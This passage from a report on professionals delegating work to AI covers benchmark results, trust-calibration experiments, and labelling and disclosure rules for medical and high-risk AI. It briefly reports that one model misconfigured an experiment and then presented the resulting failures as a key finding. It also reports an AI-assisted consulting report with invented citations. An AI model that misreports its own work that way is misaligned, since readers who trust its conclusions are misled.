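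The best models on the filings test did better but still missed nearly half the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 51.4% correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its reasoning mode, answered 52.0%. When the researchers weighted the nine kinds of question equally, o3 came first, with 46.8% to Claude's 45.9%. An analyst who mostly looks up figures could reasonably rank the models differently from one who mostly compares companies.

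Even a model that is wrong half the time can save money, if checking is quick. An expert took 16.8 minutes per question, at a cost of $25.66, while o3 took about three minutes and cost $3.79. These figures leave out the time it takes to review an answer. Suppose an analyst checks every answer from o3, catches all the errors and redoes the wrong answers from scratch. The average cost, apart from checking, is

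$3.79 + 0.486 × $25.66 = $16.26.

The analyst therefore saves money only if a check costs less than $9.40, or about six minutes of the expert's time. For a 90% accurate model at the same price, the limit would be almost 13 minutes. Looking up one revenue figure takes far less time, but checking an acquisition estimate could mean redoing most of it.

These 2025 scores are too old to guide a choice of model now. By August 2026, *FrontierFinance* (2026) described recent models as having largely mastered narrow, well-defined finance tasks. It offers a harder test of 220 open-ended research questions that involve gathering evidence from many sources and writing a full report. The graders' checklists contain 11,543 items, about 52 per question, each tied to a source.

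With a checklist that long, a model's score depends heavily on how success is defined. If a model gets each of 52 items right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 59% of its reports will be error-free. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so more reports would be error-free. But a model that gets 99% of items correct could still make a mistake in four reports out of ten, and most analysts would check its work only if they were given the second figure.

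### Tests of whole assignments

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers professional work more broadly, using tasks from 44 occupations written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, reported in October 2025 that the best models were approaching the experts in quality. Models did better when given more context about a task, so an analyst who writes a one-line prompt may get worse work than the models produced in the benchmark.

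Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval's subjects are based on their share of the economy instead of on where advanced AI matters most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields including finance, quantitative trading and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026 even though they describe it as bad at software engineering, so an overall winner can still be a poor choice for one kind of work.

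Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own employees' jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

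The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work if a person submitted it. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake would have been easy to miss in a finished, well-written report, and an analyst who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models' abilities.

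In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Epoch's test may make AI look less useful than it is. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the average score covers only the work that AI still can't do. Epoch's staff also set the standard for their own jobs, and another employer might accept rougher work.

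| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mock CFA exams, Patel and colleagues | Enough correct answers to pass | Six reasoning models passed every level in 2025 |
| Questions on company filings, Bigeard and colleagues | Every key point right, with no contradictions | 52.0% for the best model in 2025 |
| Tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues | Work as good as an expert's, or better | Best models approaching experts in 2025 |
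| Epoch's own work, Hong and colleagues | Meeting every requirement for an employee | Best models met 65% of requirements in October 2026 |

A newer test, ORGWorld, puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The gap between the best models and the rest is much wider than on the CFA exams, where all the leading models passed.

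These benchmarks mostly test models working alone. A consultant who reviews a model's draft might add the missing third of Epoch's requirements in ten minutes, or might approve it without noticing the gap. Experiments like the one at BCG measure that difference, but they take much longer to run than a benchmark, and the model is often out of date by the time results appear.

### The Deloitte report

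In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalizes people on welfare. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem. The report attributed a book that Rudge had never heard of to one of his colleagues. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model, but it didn't say that the model had caused the errors.

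The news agency's account doesn't describe how Deloitte checked the references before delivering the report. Deloitte missed errors that a simple search would have caught, and so did the department that published the report. Looking up 100 references at A$10 each would have cost A$1,000, so cost is a poor explanation for not checking them, as it was for the lawyers who filed invented cases.

The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but if the recommendations didn't depend on the missing sources, it isn't clear why the report cited them. Replacing a false reference is also much easier than checking whether the argument it supported was sound.

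### Professionals who discount AI

The consultants at BCG relied on AI too much, but some finance professionals have made the opposite mistake. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's complex accounting estimate. Some believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others believed it came from a human specialist. Those who believed it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the client's figures, particularly when the client's estimate rested on relatively objective data.

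*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, so today's auditors and forecasters may behave differently. The type of task could also explain some of the contrast with the BCG consultants, since people may follow AI more readily when doing so saves work than when it creates more. An auditor who accepts the AI's evidence has to challenge a client and defend that challenge, while a consultant who accepts GPT-4's answer has a finished memo and can stop work sooner.

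### How soon mistakes come to light

A professional who trusts an exam score too much can adjust after seeing the AI's mistakes, but some mistakes take much longer to surface than others. That delay varies at least as much within each profession as between professions.

A financial analyst can check a revenue figure against the company's filing in a minute. A forecast of next quarter's earnings can take a few months to check. Advice to buy a stock is harder to judge, because the price also depends on luck. If an AI tool picks the better of two stocks 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800 picks to reliably distinguish it from a coin toss by the usual statistical standards. An analyst who makes 80 picks a year would need almost ten years, and would have changed AI models many times by then.

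In law, an opponent may expose an invented case within weeks of the filing that cites it, but a badly drafted contract clause may do no harm for years, and nobody will notice it unless the parties fall out. A doctor may see within hours that a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure, but may never hear about a missed cancer if another hospital finds it.

Consultants may have the least feedback. The brand task at BCG had a known answer because the researchers built one into the case. A real client who invests in the wrong brand sees only how that brand performs. If sales rise, the advice looks good even if the other brand would have done much better.

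Biswas and colleagues found in their delegation experiment that quick feedback doesn't guarantee quick learning. The fastest feedback can also be misleading, because it tends to concern simple, well-defined tasks, which current models do best. An analyst who checks 100 of a model's revenue figures and finds no mistakes has good evidence about its revenue figures, but not about its valuation of the company, because models' abilities vary unevenly across tasks (the "jagged frontier").

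Firms can speed up feedback by testing a model on old assignments whose outcomes they know. A bank could ask it to forecast earnings for several past quarters and compare the forecasts with the actual results. But the model's training data may include those results, which would make its forecasts look far better than they are. Bigeard and colleagues faced a similar problem and focused their questions on documents published in 2024 or later, after most of their models' training data ended. A bank testing a current model would need much more recent quarters, and there may be only one or two.

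## Experiments that tell users how accurate an AI is

A bank that tests a model on its own past assignments gets a figure, such as 90% of summaries acceptable. Showing analysts that figure may improve their decisions, or it may only change how often they follow the model. Researchers have studied the effect of such figures on several thousand people, nearly all laypeople recruited online.

### A true figure about other cases

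Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran three experiments for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, they read a profile, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

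In the first experiment, 1,994 people either learned nothing about the model's accuracy or read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of other cases. All four figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models that scored differently on 500 test cases. The models made identical predictions about the 40 dates, and 80% of those predictions were correct, so the stated figure could change only how readily people followed the predictions.

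People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as giving no figure. When participants initially disagreed with the model, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. This fell to 1.4% after they learned, halfway through, that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. A bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no significant difference, but a client or patient could lose far more than that.

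The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure still had an effect after the model got all of the first 20 dates right, but had no detectable effect after it got only 11 right. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%) had a lasting effect, even after a poor start. Observed accuracy had an effect whatever figure people had read.

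Whether 20 cases are strong evidence against an accuracy figure from a large test depends on how far the results fall from that figure. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so 16 correct predictions are weak evidence against the 90%. It will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries. Participants who stopped believing the 90% after seeing 11 correct predictions were sensible to do so, because the figure evidently didn't apply to the cases they saw. A lawyer who knows a model's exam score and has checked 20 of its summaries is in a similar position, because the exam is a large sample of somewhat different work and the summaries are a small sample of the work the lawyer might delegate.

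When people have no accuracy figure, they find other ways to judge a model. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) used the same dating task and varied how often a model agreed with participants on cases they felt sure about. Participants relied more on a model that agreed with them more often. This is risky because people who are confidently wrong will prefer a model that shares their mistakes. Once participants knew the model's overall accuracy on those cases, agreement no longer had much influence, so an accuracy figure can help by replacing a less reliable way of judging. Doctors who try out a tool on questions they think they can answer are also judging it largely by whether it agrees with them.

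Even a description without numbers can affect people's judgment of an AI. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) showed non-experts a simulated system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. People agreed more with its output and were more willing to use it when the description made the model sound advanced rather than basic.

### Following the right share of advice

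People in the dating experiments agreed with the model only about 80% of the time even when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) considers whether people follow accurate systems too rarely because they don't really understand what the percentage means.

In one experiment, 281 people on Prolific approved or rejected ten loan applications with advice from an AI. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third got the percentage with an analogy comparing the AI's reliability to a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

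Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The result for the percentage fits the dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% also made little difference. People who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the AI better. But the analogy group got 48% of the decisions right, compared with 55% for the group that saw the percentage alone and 54% for the group that saw neither. A second study, in which 248 people saw all three analogies, also found no improvement in reliance.

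Accuracy averaged 52% across the three groups. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so participants could have scored 70% by accepting all its advice. They agreed with about 70% of it, which seems appropriate for an AI that is right 70% of the time.

Unfortunately, the 70% of recommendations that participants agreed with included many of the wrong ones. About half of their mistakes came from agreeing with bad advice and half from rejecting good advice. Given the AI's accuracy, that implies they agreed with roughly 81% of its wrong recommendations and 66% of its right ones. Some of the agreement with wrong recommendations was probably coincidence, with the person and the AI making the same mistake, since people without AI got only 43% of these applications right in a pilot study. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill, which a clearer explanation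 of the AI's accuracy would not correct.

### When the AI is worse than people expect

An accuracy figure helped in a study of lie detection. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Prolific users transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

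The guesses came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch. That figure was unusually relevant because it described the AI's performance on the same cases they were deciding.

| AI's accuracy | People's own accuracy | Result when the accuracy was hidden | Result when people knew it |
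|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Significantly worse than on their own | No significant loss |
| 40% | 41% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No improvement |
| 60% | 37% | Better than on their own | Better than on their own |

Telling people how accurate the AI was made the most difference when the AI was least accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how many guesses they thought the AI had got right, and those with a poor AI overestimated it. People with the 60% accurate AI already expected about that much, so they had no reason to change what they did when told the figure.

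If the same is true at work, an accuracy figure will be most useful when an AI has a strong reputation but performs poorly on the task. For example, an analyst impressed by GPT-4o's passing CFA results would have good reason to stop delegating research to it after seeing its score on company filings.

A general warning that an AI is unreliable may be less effective than an accuracy figure. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes a study at Aalto University in Finland in which people matched letters on a screen, once alone and once supposedly with help from an AI. Half of the participants read that the AI was reliable and would improve their performance, and the other half read that it was unreliable and would worsen it. There was no AI, but both groups worked faster and more attentively when they thought there was one, and even skeptical people expected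 it to help. An online replication had similar results.

Participants in the Aalto study received no real advice, so it doesn't show that people would follow an AI after reading that it is unreliable. It suggests that a small "AI can make mistakes" notice won't do much to lower expectations. It also makes before-and-after comparisons of AI tools harder to trust, since some of an apparent gain may come from people's belief that they have help.

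### Choosing between good and bad systems

A professional choosing between products faces a further problem, because some weak systems also have excellent test scores. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with 330 people on Prolific. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

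The researchers designed good systems to be right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, and participants didn't know how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, meaning they also saw each system's accuracy on a test, which was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones. These high-scoring poor systems represent products that do well on a benchmark but badly elsewhere. A last group, with nine poor systems, got full disclosure, which added a rating of each system's training data that exposed all the poor ones.

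The table shows that the test scores are worth less when more systems are poor. The second and third columns follow from the study's design. The last column is the measured difference in earnings between people who saw the scores and people who saw only names.

| Poor systems out of ten | Expected accuracy of a random choice | Expected accuracy of a high-scoring system | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
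|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (possibly chance) |

When nine systems are poor, the score is as accurate as before, but only one of the four systems with a high score is good. The researchers assumed that people would be about 55% accurate on their own. With six poor systems, delegating is therefore worse than working alone if people can't see the scores, but better if they can. With nine, it is worse either way.

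Seeing test scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated. People who saw the scores earned more coins because they picked better systems. The gain was worth about one more correct answer in ten when three or six systems were poor. Across both groups, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They should have delegated more when three were poor and almost never when nine were.

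With full disclosure, people earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than with no disclosure, the equivalent of three more correct answers. But even when they could identify a system as 90% accurate, they delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost each person about 147 coins. This group had only 30 people. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a preference for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons for the low delegation.

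The market unrealistically included AI that was right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing at random. Few commercial products are that bad. If the systems had differed less in quality, the scores would have saved people fewer coins.

### Why an average can't identify the wrong answers

The market experiment shows that an average can help people choose a system. They must then decide separately whether to accept each answer.

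Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a user working alone gets 70. If the user knows only these scores and can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all. Rejecting ten at random, to match the 10% error rate, would on average discard nine right answers and one wrong one. The user would get seven of those ten questions right, lowering the total from 90 to 88.

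Professionals usually have information beyond the AI's accuracy. If a doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis disagrees with an AI that is 90% accurate, the AI has about a 69% chance of being right. A doctor who is 95% sure should keep the original diagnosis, because the AI's chance is then only about 32%. In general, professionals should follow the AI when their own confidence is lower than its accuracy. The same rule appears in Almog's model of freelancers.

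So an average can guide individual decisions when a person combines it with knowledge of the case. But the rule requires people to judge their own confidence well, and the loan experiment suggests that many don't. The rule also assumes that the person and the AI make independent mistakes and that the AI is 90% accurate on this kind of case. It is least useful to doctors outside their own field, where they have little knowledge to compare with the AI's answer.

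The alternative is a signal attached to each answer, such as a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. To be useful, the scores also have to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If an AI is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

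The costs in the lawyer's contract summary example show how good a signal has to be. A check costs $100 and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. Suppose the lawyer has 100 summaries, 10 of which contain an error, and the software flags 20 as uncertain.

| Summaries the lawyer checks | Bad summaries among them | Average cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | $500 |
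| 20 at random | 2 of 10 | $430 |
| 20 flagged by a fair signal | 7 of 10 | $205 |
| 20 flagged by a good signal | 9 of 10 | $115 |
| All 100 | 10 of 10 | $150 |

The good signal saves $35 per summary compared with checking everything. The fair signal is much better than chance, but a lawyer who relies on it to skip checking the other 80 loses $55 per summary, because three bad summaries go out unchecked. At these prices, checking only the flagged summaries saves money if they include at least nine of the ten bad ones. Before skipping any checks, a firm would need to know how often errors occur in the answers the software doesn't flag.

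### Confidence scores

People don't necessarily act on confidence scores. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the dating task with 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers and added a confidence score to every prediction. Half of the participants saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and the other half saw only scores between 80% and 100%. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%.

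The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, after participants had learned the observed accuracy. An effect of 0.2 is a small difference between groups, and 0.8 is a large one.

| Higher value of | Belief that predictions are right | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No detectable effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

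Higher confidence scores made people believe the model's predictions more but didn't make them switch to those predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate. When asked how likely a prediction was to be right, participants may also have just repeated the number on the screen.

This experiment compared people who saw only high confidence scores with people who saw only low ones, so it is better evidence of how people respond to a model with high scores overall than of how they respond to a high score on one answer. A lawyer would want to know whether people reject the low-scoring answers from a single model. Following the scores wouldn't have helped much for three of the four models, because only one had scores that clearly tracked which of its predictions were right (a correlation of 0.64, compared with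 0.18 to 0.28 for the others).

Other experiments have compared answers from the same model, with mixed results. In one cited by He and colleagues, people switched to high-confidence predictions more often than to low-confidence ones. In another they cite, confidence scores didn't make people's decisions more accurate.

The best recent evidence is Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial, in which doctors who saw traffic-light ratings did better. The ratings came from language models other than ChatGPT. Such ratings are a sensible way to catch an error that researchers have planted in an otherwise good answer, but they would probably work less well on a mistake that all the models tend to make.

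### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Mechanical Turk workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were correct. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

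| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy by nine points. The general wording had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

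The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still improved accuracy. They seem to have made people more careful in general, since the first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%).

More caution helped because this AI was right only half the time. People without AI were right 74% of the time, and 93% of their answers drew on their own internet searches. If hedges make people ignore the AI and search instead, they get about 24 more answers right per 100 with this AI, but 16 fewer with one that is 90% accurate. For a good AI, the hedges therefore have to appear mainly on the wrong answers. Current models don't always express doubt where they should, as GPT-6 Astra's guessing in Artificial Analysis's test showed.

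### Sources

The AI's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment included links, which also let users check individual answers. Participants clicked a link for only about a third of the answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. People who read only the links' titles may account for part of the gap. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

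Hedges did prompt some checking. In the first-person group, the share of answers that people checked with their own internet search rose from 23% to 34% when the AI sounded unsure. A lawyer might likewise be more likely to read a case if the software expressed doubt about it, but hedges wouldn't help when the software confidently misreads a case or leaves out an argument.

Links also didn't make the AI worth using in this experiment, because people with the unhedged AI took about half a minute longer per question than people without AI and got fewer answers right.

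### Would professionals do better?

Lawyers and doctors know more about their subject than the laypeople in most of these studies, and have more to lose from a mistake. But there is little evidence on how they use accuracy figures and confidence scores, and most of it concerns doctors. Erlei and colleagues summarize two studies of specialized medical AI. In one, endoscopists rationally combined the AI's advice with their own judgment. In the other, radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. That is a problem for confidence scores, because a low score is useful only if the doctor responds to it.

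Qazi's trial is more encouraging, but its doctors had training in AI and saw a benchmark figure alongside the ratings. Giving some doctors only the figure and others only the ratings would show which of the two helped.

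## Labels, disclosure rules and task-level reliability reports

Doctors and lawyers can use an accuracy figure only if someone measures it on work like theirs and shares it with them. Developers publish a lot about their systems, partly by choice and partly because the law requires it, but most of this describes a system as a whole rather than its error rate on a particular task.

### Model cards and labels for doctors

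*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short document in a standard format that describes what a model is for, what it is not for, what data its developers used and how well it performs. The card also breaks results down by group and condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. One example in the paper gives separate error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

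The format suits a model built for one task, but a general chatbot can be used for thousands, and no card could list an error rate for each. Developers of leading models instead publish "system cards," which mostly report benchmark scores and safety tests. Some are more than 100 pages long, yet a lawyer could read one in full without learning how well the model summarizes contracts.

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for doctors in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page Model Facts label resembles the label on a medicine, with directions and warnings as well as performance figures. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns doctors not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. A headline score leaves out such limits on where the measured performance applies.

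### The US rule and its repeal

Both formats are voluntary, but in January 2024 the US government made something similar compulsory for part of the market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Developers don't have to seek certification, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In ONC's 2021 survey data, published in the Federal Register, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software.

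From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes." According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and the plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to see a plain-language description on screen or through a link.

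The rule defined predictive tools broadly enough that it seems to include language models. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes technology that learns from training data and produces a recommendation or analysis. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that only developers of certified software had to comply, and only for tools they supplied as part of that software. The rule therefore didn't cover ChatGPT or OpenEvidence when a doctor opened them in a browser.

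ONC has now repealed the requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review written for Congress. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cut only 14, but it still removed the AI labels. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers also no longer have to show that they manage the tools' risks and watch for declining performance.

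ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. It also said that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the proposed removal. Some replied that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety.

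Both sides could be right about who reads the labels. A purchasing committee may read a label once for a tool that hundreds of doctors then use, so the number of doctors who open the label is a poor measure of its value. The commenters' case would be stronger if they could point to hospitals that had rejected or restricted a tool because of something on its label. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the labels, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

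Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small practice has much less bargaining power. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the practice can't count on a regulator having checked them.

### The EU's instructions for use

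The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a delegating professional needs. Providers of "high-risk" systems will have to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how they measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm. The instructions must also explain how people should oversee the system. The Act mentions automation bias as something those people should be aware of.

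These obligations were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU passed an amendment postponing them. It took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes AI for hiring, education and credit assessment. The original Act put many AI medical devices in the embedded group.

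Much professional work falls outside both groups. The high-risk rules cover tools that help judges research the law and systems that banks use to decide who can borrow money, but not tools that summarize contracts for lawyers or help analysts read company filings. They cover a general chatbot only if its provider intends it for a high-risk use, though a hospital that turned one into an emergency triage system could take on the provider's duties. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build products on them, but not to the professionals who use those products.

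| Disclosure | Main reader | Status in early December 2026 | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Anyone | Voluntary | Often published, but rarely with error rates by task |
| Model Facts label | Doctors | Voluntary | Not designed for them |
| US source attributes | Users of certified health records | Required until December 28, then repealed | Outside, unless supplied as part of the certified software |
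| EU instructions for use | Organizations that use high-risk AI | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outside, unless intended for a high-risk use |

### What people take from a label

There is little evidence about how professionals use labels, but a recent experiment tested labels on patients. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The patients compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

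| Change to the label | Effect on the chance of trusting the device |
|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19 points |
| High accuracy instead of low | +17 points |
| Mentions that a health care provider verifies results | +16 points |
| Mentions benefits over usual care | +14 points |
| External validation instead of internal | +3 points |
| Proactive safety checks instead of reactive | No detectable effect |

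Patients cared about accuracy but hardly at all about external validation, which tests a model on data from elsewhere. Hospitals should care a great deal about external validation, because a model can do well on its developer's data and badly on new patients. High accuracy raised willingness to use the device by 21 points among patients who were good at reading health information, but by only 8 points among the rest.

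About 84% of the patients' ratings described the labels as easy to understand, but people can find a label easy and still misread it. The participants were also volunteers, nearly four in five had a university degree, and the researchers had asked them to read the labels. The study therefore doesn't contradict ONC's claim that doctors rarely open labels, because people may understand a label when asked to read it and still never open one at work.

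### How often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis's guess rate, which is based only on the questions a model can't answer correctly, could help professionals decide how much to trust a confident answer. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate," so a reader could easily conclude that 59% of Astra's answers are false. To find out how many answers are false, the reader also needs the model's accuracy. If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and has a guess rate of g, then

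share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − a) × g.

The table applies this to three imaginary models. Models A and B have Astra's guess rate and model C has Argon's, but the accuracy figures are invented.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 59% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| B | 95% | 59% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 50% | 4% | 2% | 48% | 4% |

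A and B have the same guess rate, but a user of A gets a wrong answer far more often than a user of B. C almost never guesses, yet its answers are wrong slightly more often than B's, and it leaves nearly half the questions for the user to research. A model that refused every question would have a guess rate of zero, which is a perfect score.

The guess rate is still worth publishing if accuracy and the share of declined questions appear next to it. It shows whether users can expect a warning when a model doesn't know the answer. With a rate of 59%, a confident tone is weak evidence that the model does know.

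It is less useful for the lawyer's contract summary. The model doesn't have to recall the facts, because they are in the contract, and its likely mistakes are misreading a clause or leaving one out. A model that overlooks a renewal clause has neither declined to answer a question about it nor guessed.

### Grading the evidence instead of the answer

In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the published evidence behind each of its answers. It uses GRADE, a framework that the World Health Organization and many guideline writers use to judge medical evidence. GRADE has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and moves down if, for example, the trials were biased or small, or their results were inconsistent.

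This is useful because a doctor should treat a recommendation based on several large trials differently from one based on a few case reports. But a high grade doesn't mean the answer is right. If a doctor asks for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with kidney failure, the answer could cite excellent trials and still give the dose for someone with healthy kidneys. An answer about a rare disease could get a low grade even though it accurately explains that nobody has run a good trial.

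OpenEvidence argues that an answer is as trustworthy as the evidence behind it is strong. It contrasts its grades, which every doctor can see, with reviewers who approve answers in private. Openness is an advantage, but the argument holds only if the AI has read the evidence correctly. The systematic review of OpenEvidence found that it doesn't always do so. A grade for the cited evidence also can't reveal omissions.

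A fairly simple study could show whether the grades help doctors decide which answers to check. Specialists would look for errors in several hundred answers without seeing the grades, and researchers would compare the error rates for each grade. If 5% of answers were wrong at every grade, the grades would not help find the errors, even if they described the evidence perfectly.

### A specimen report for contract summaries

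A task-level reliability report would start from the decision the professional has to make. The example below is for our lawyer's contract summaries, and all its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
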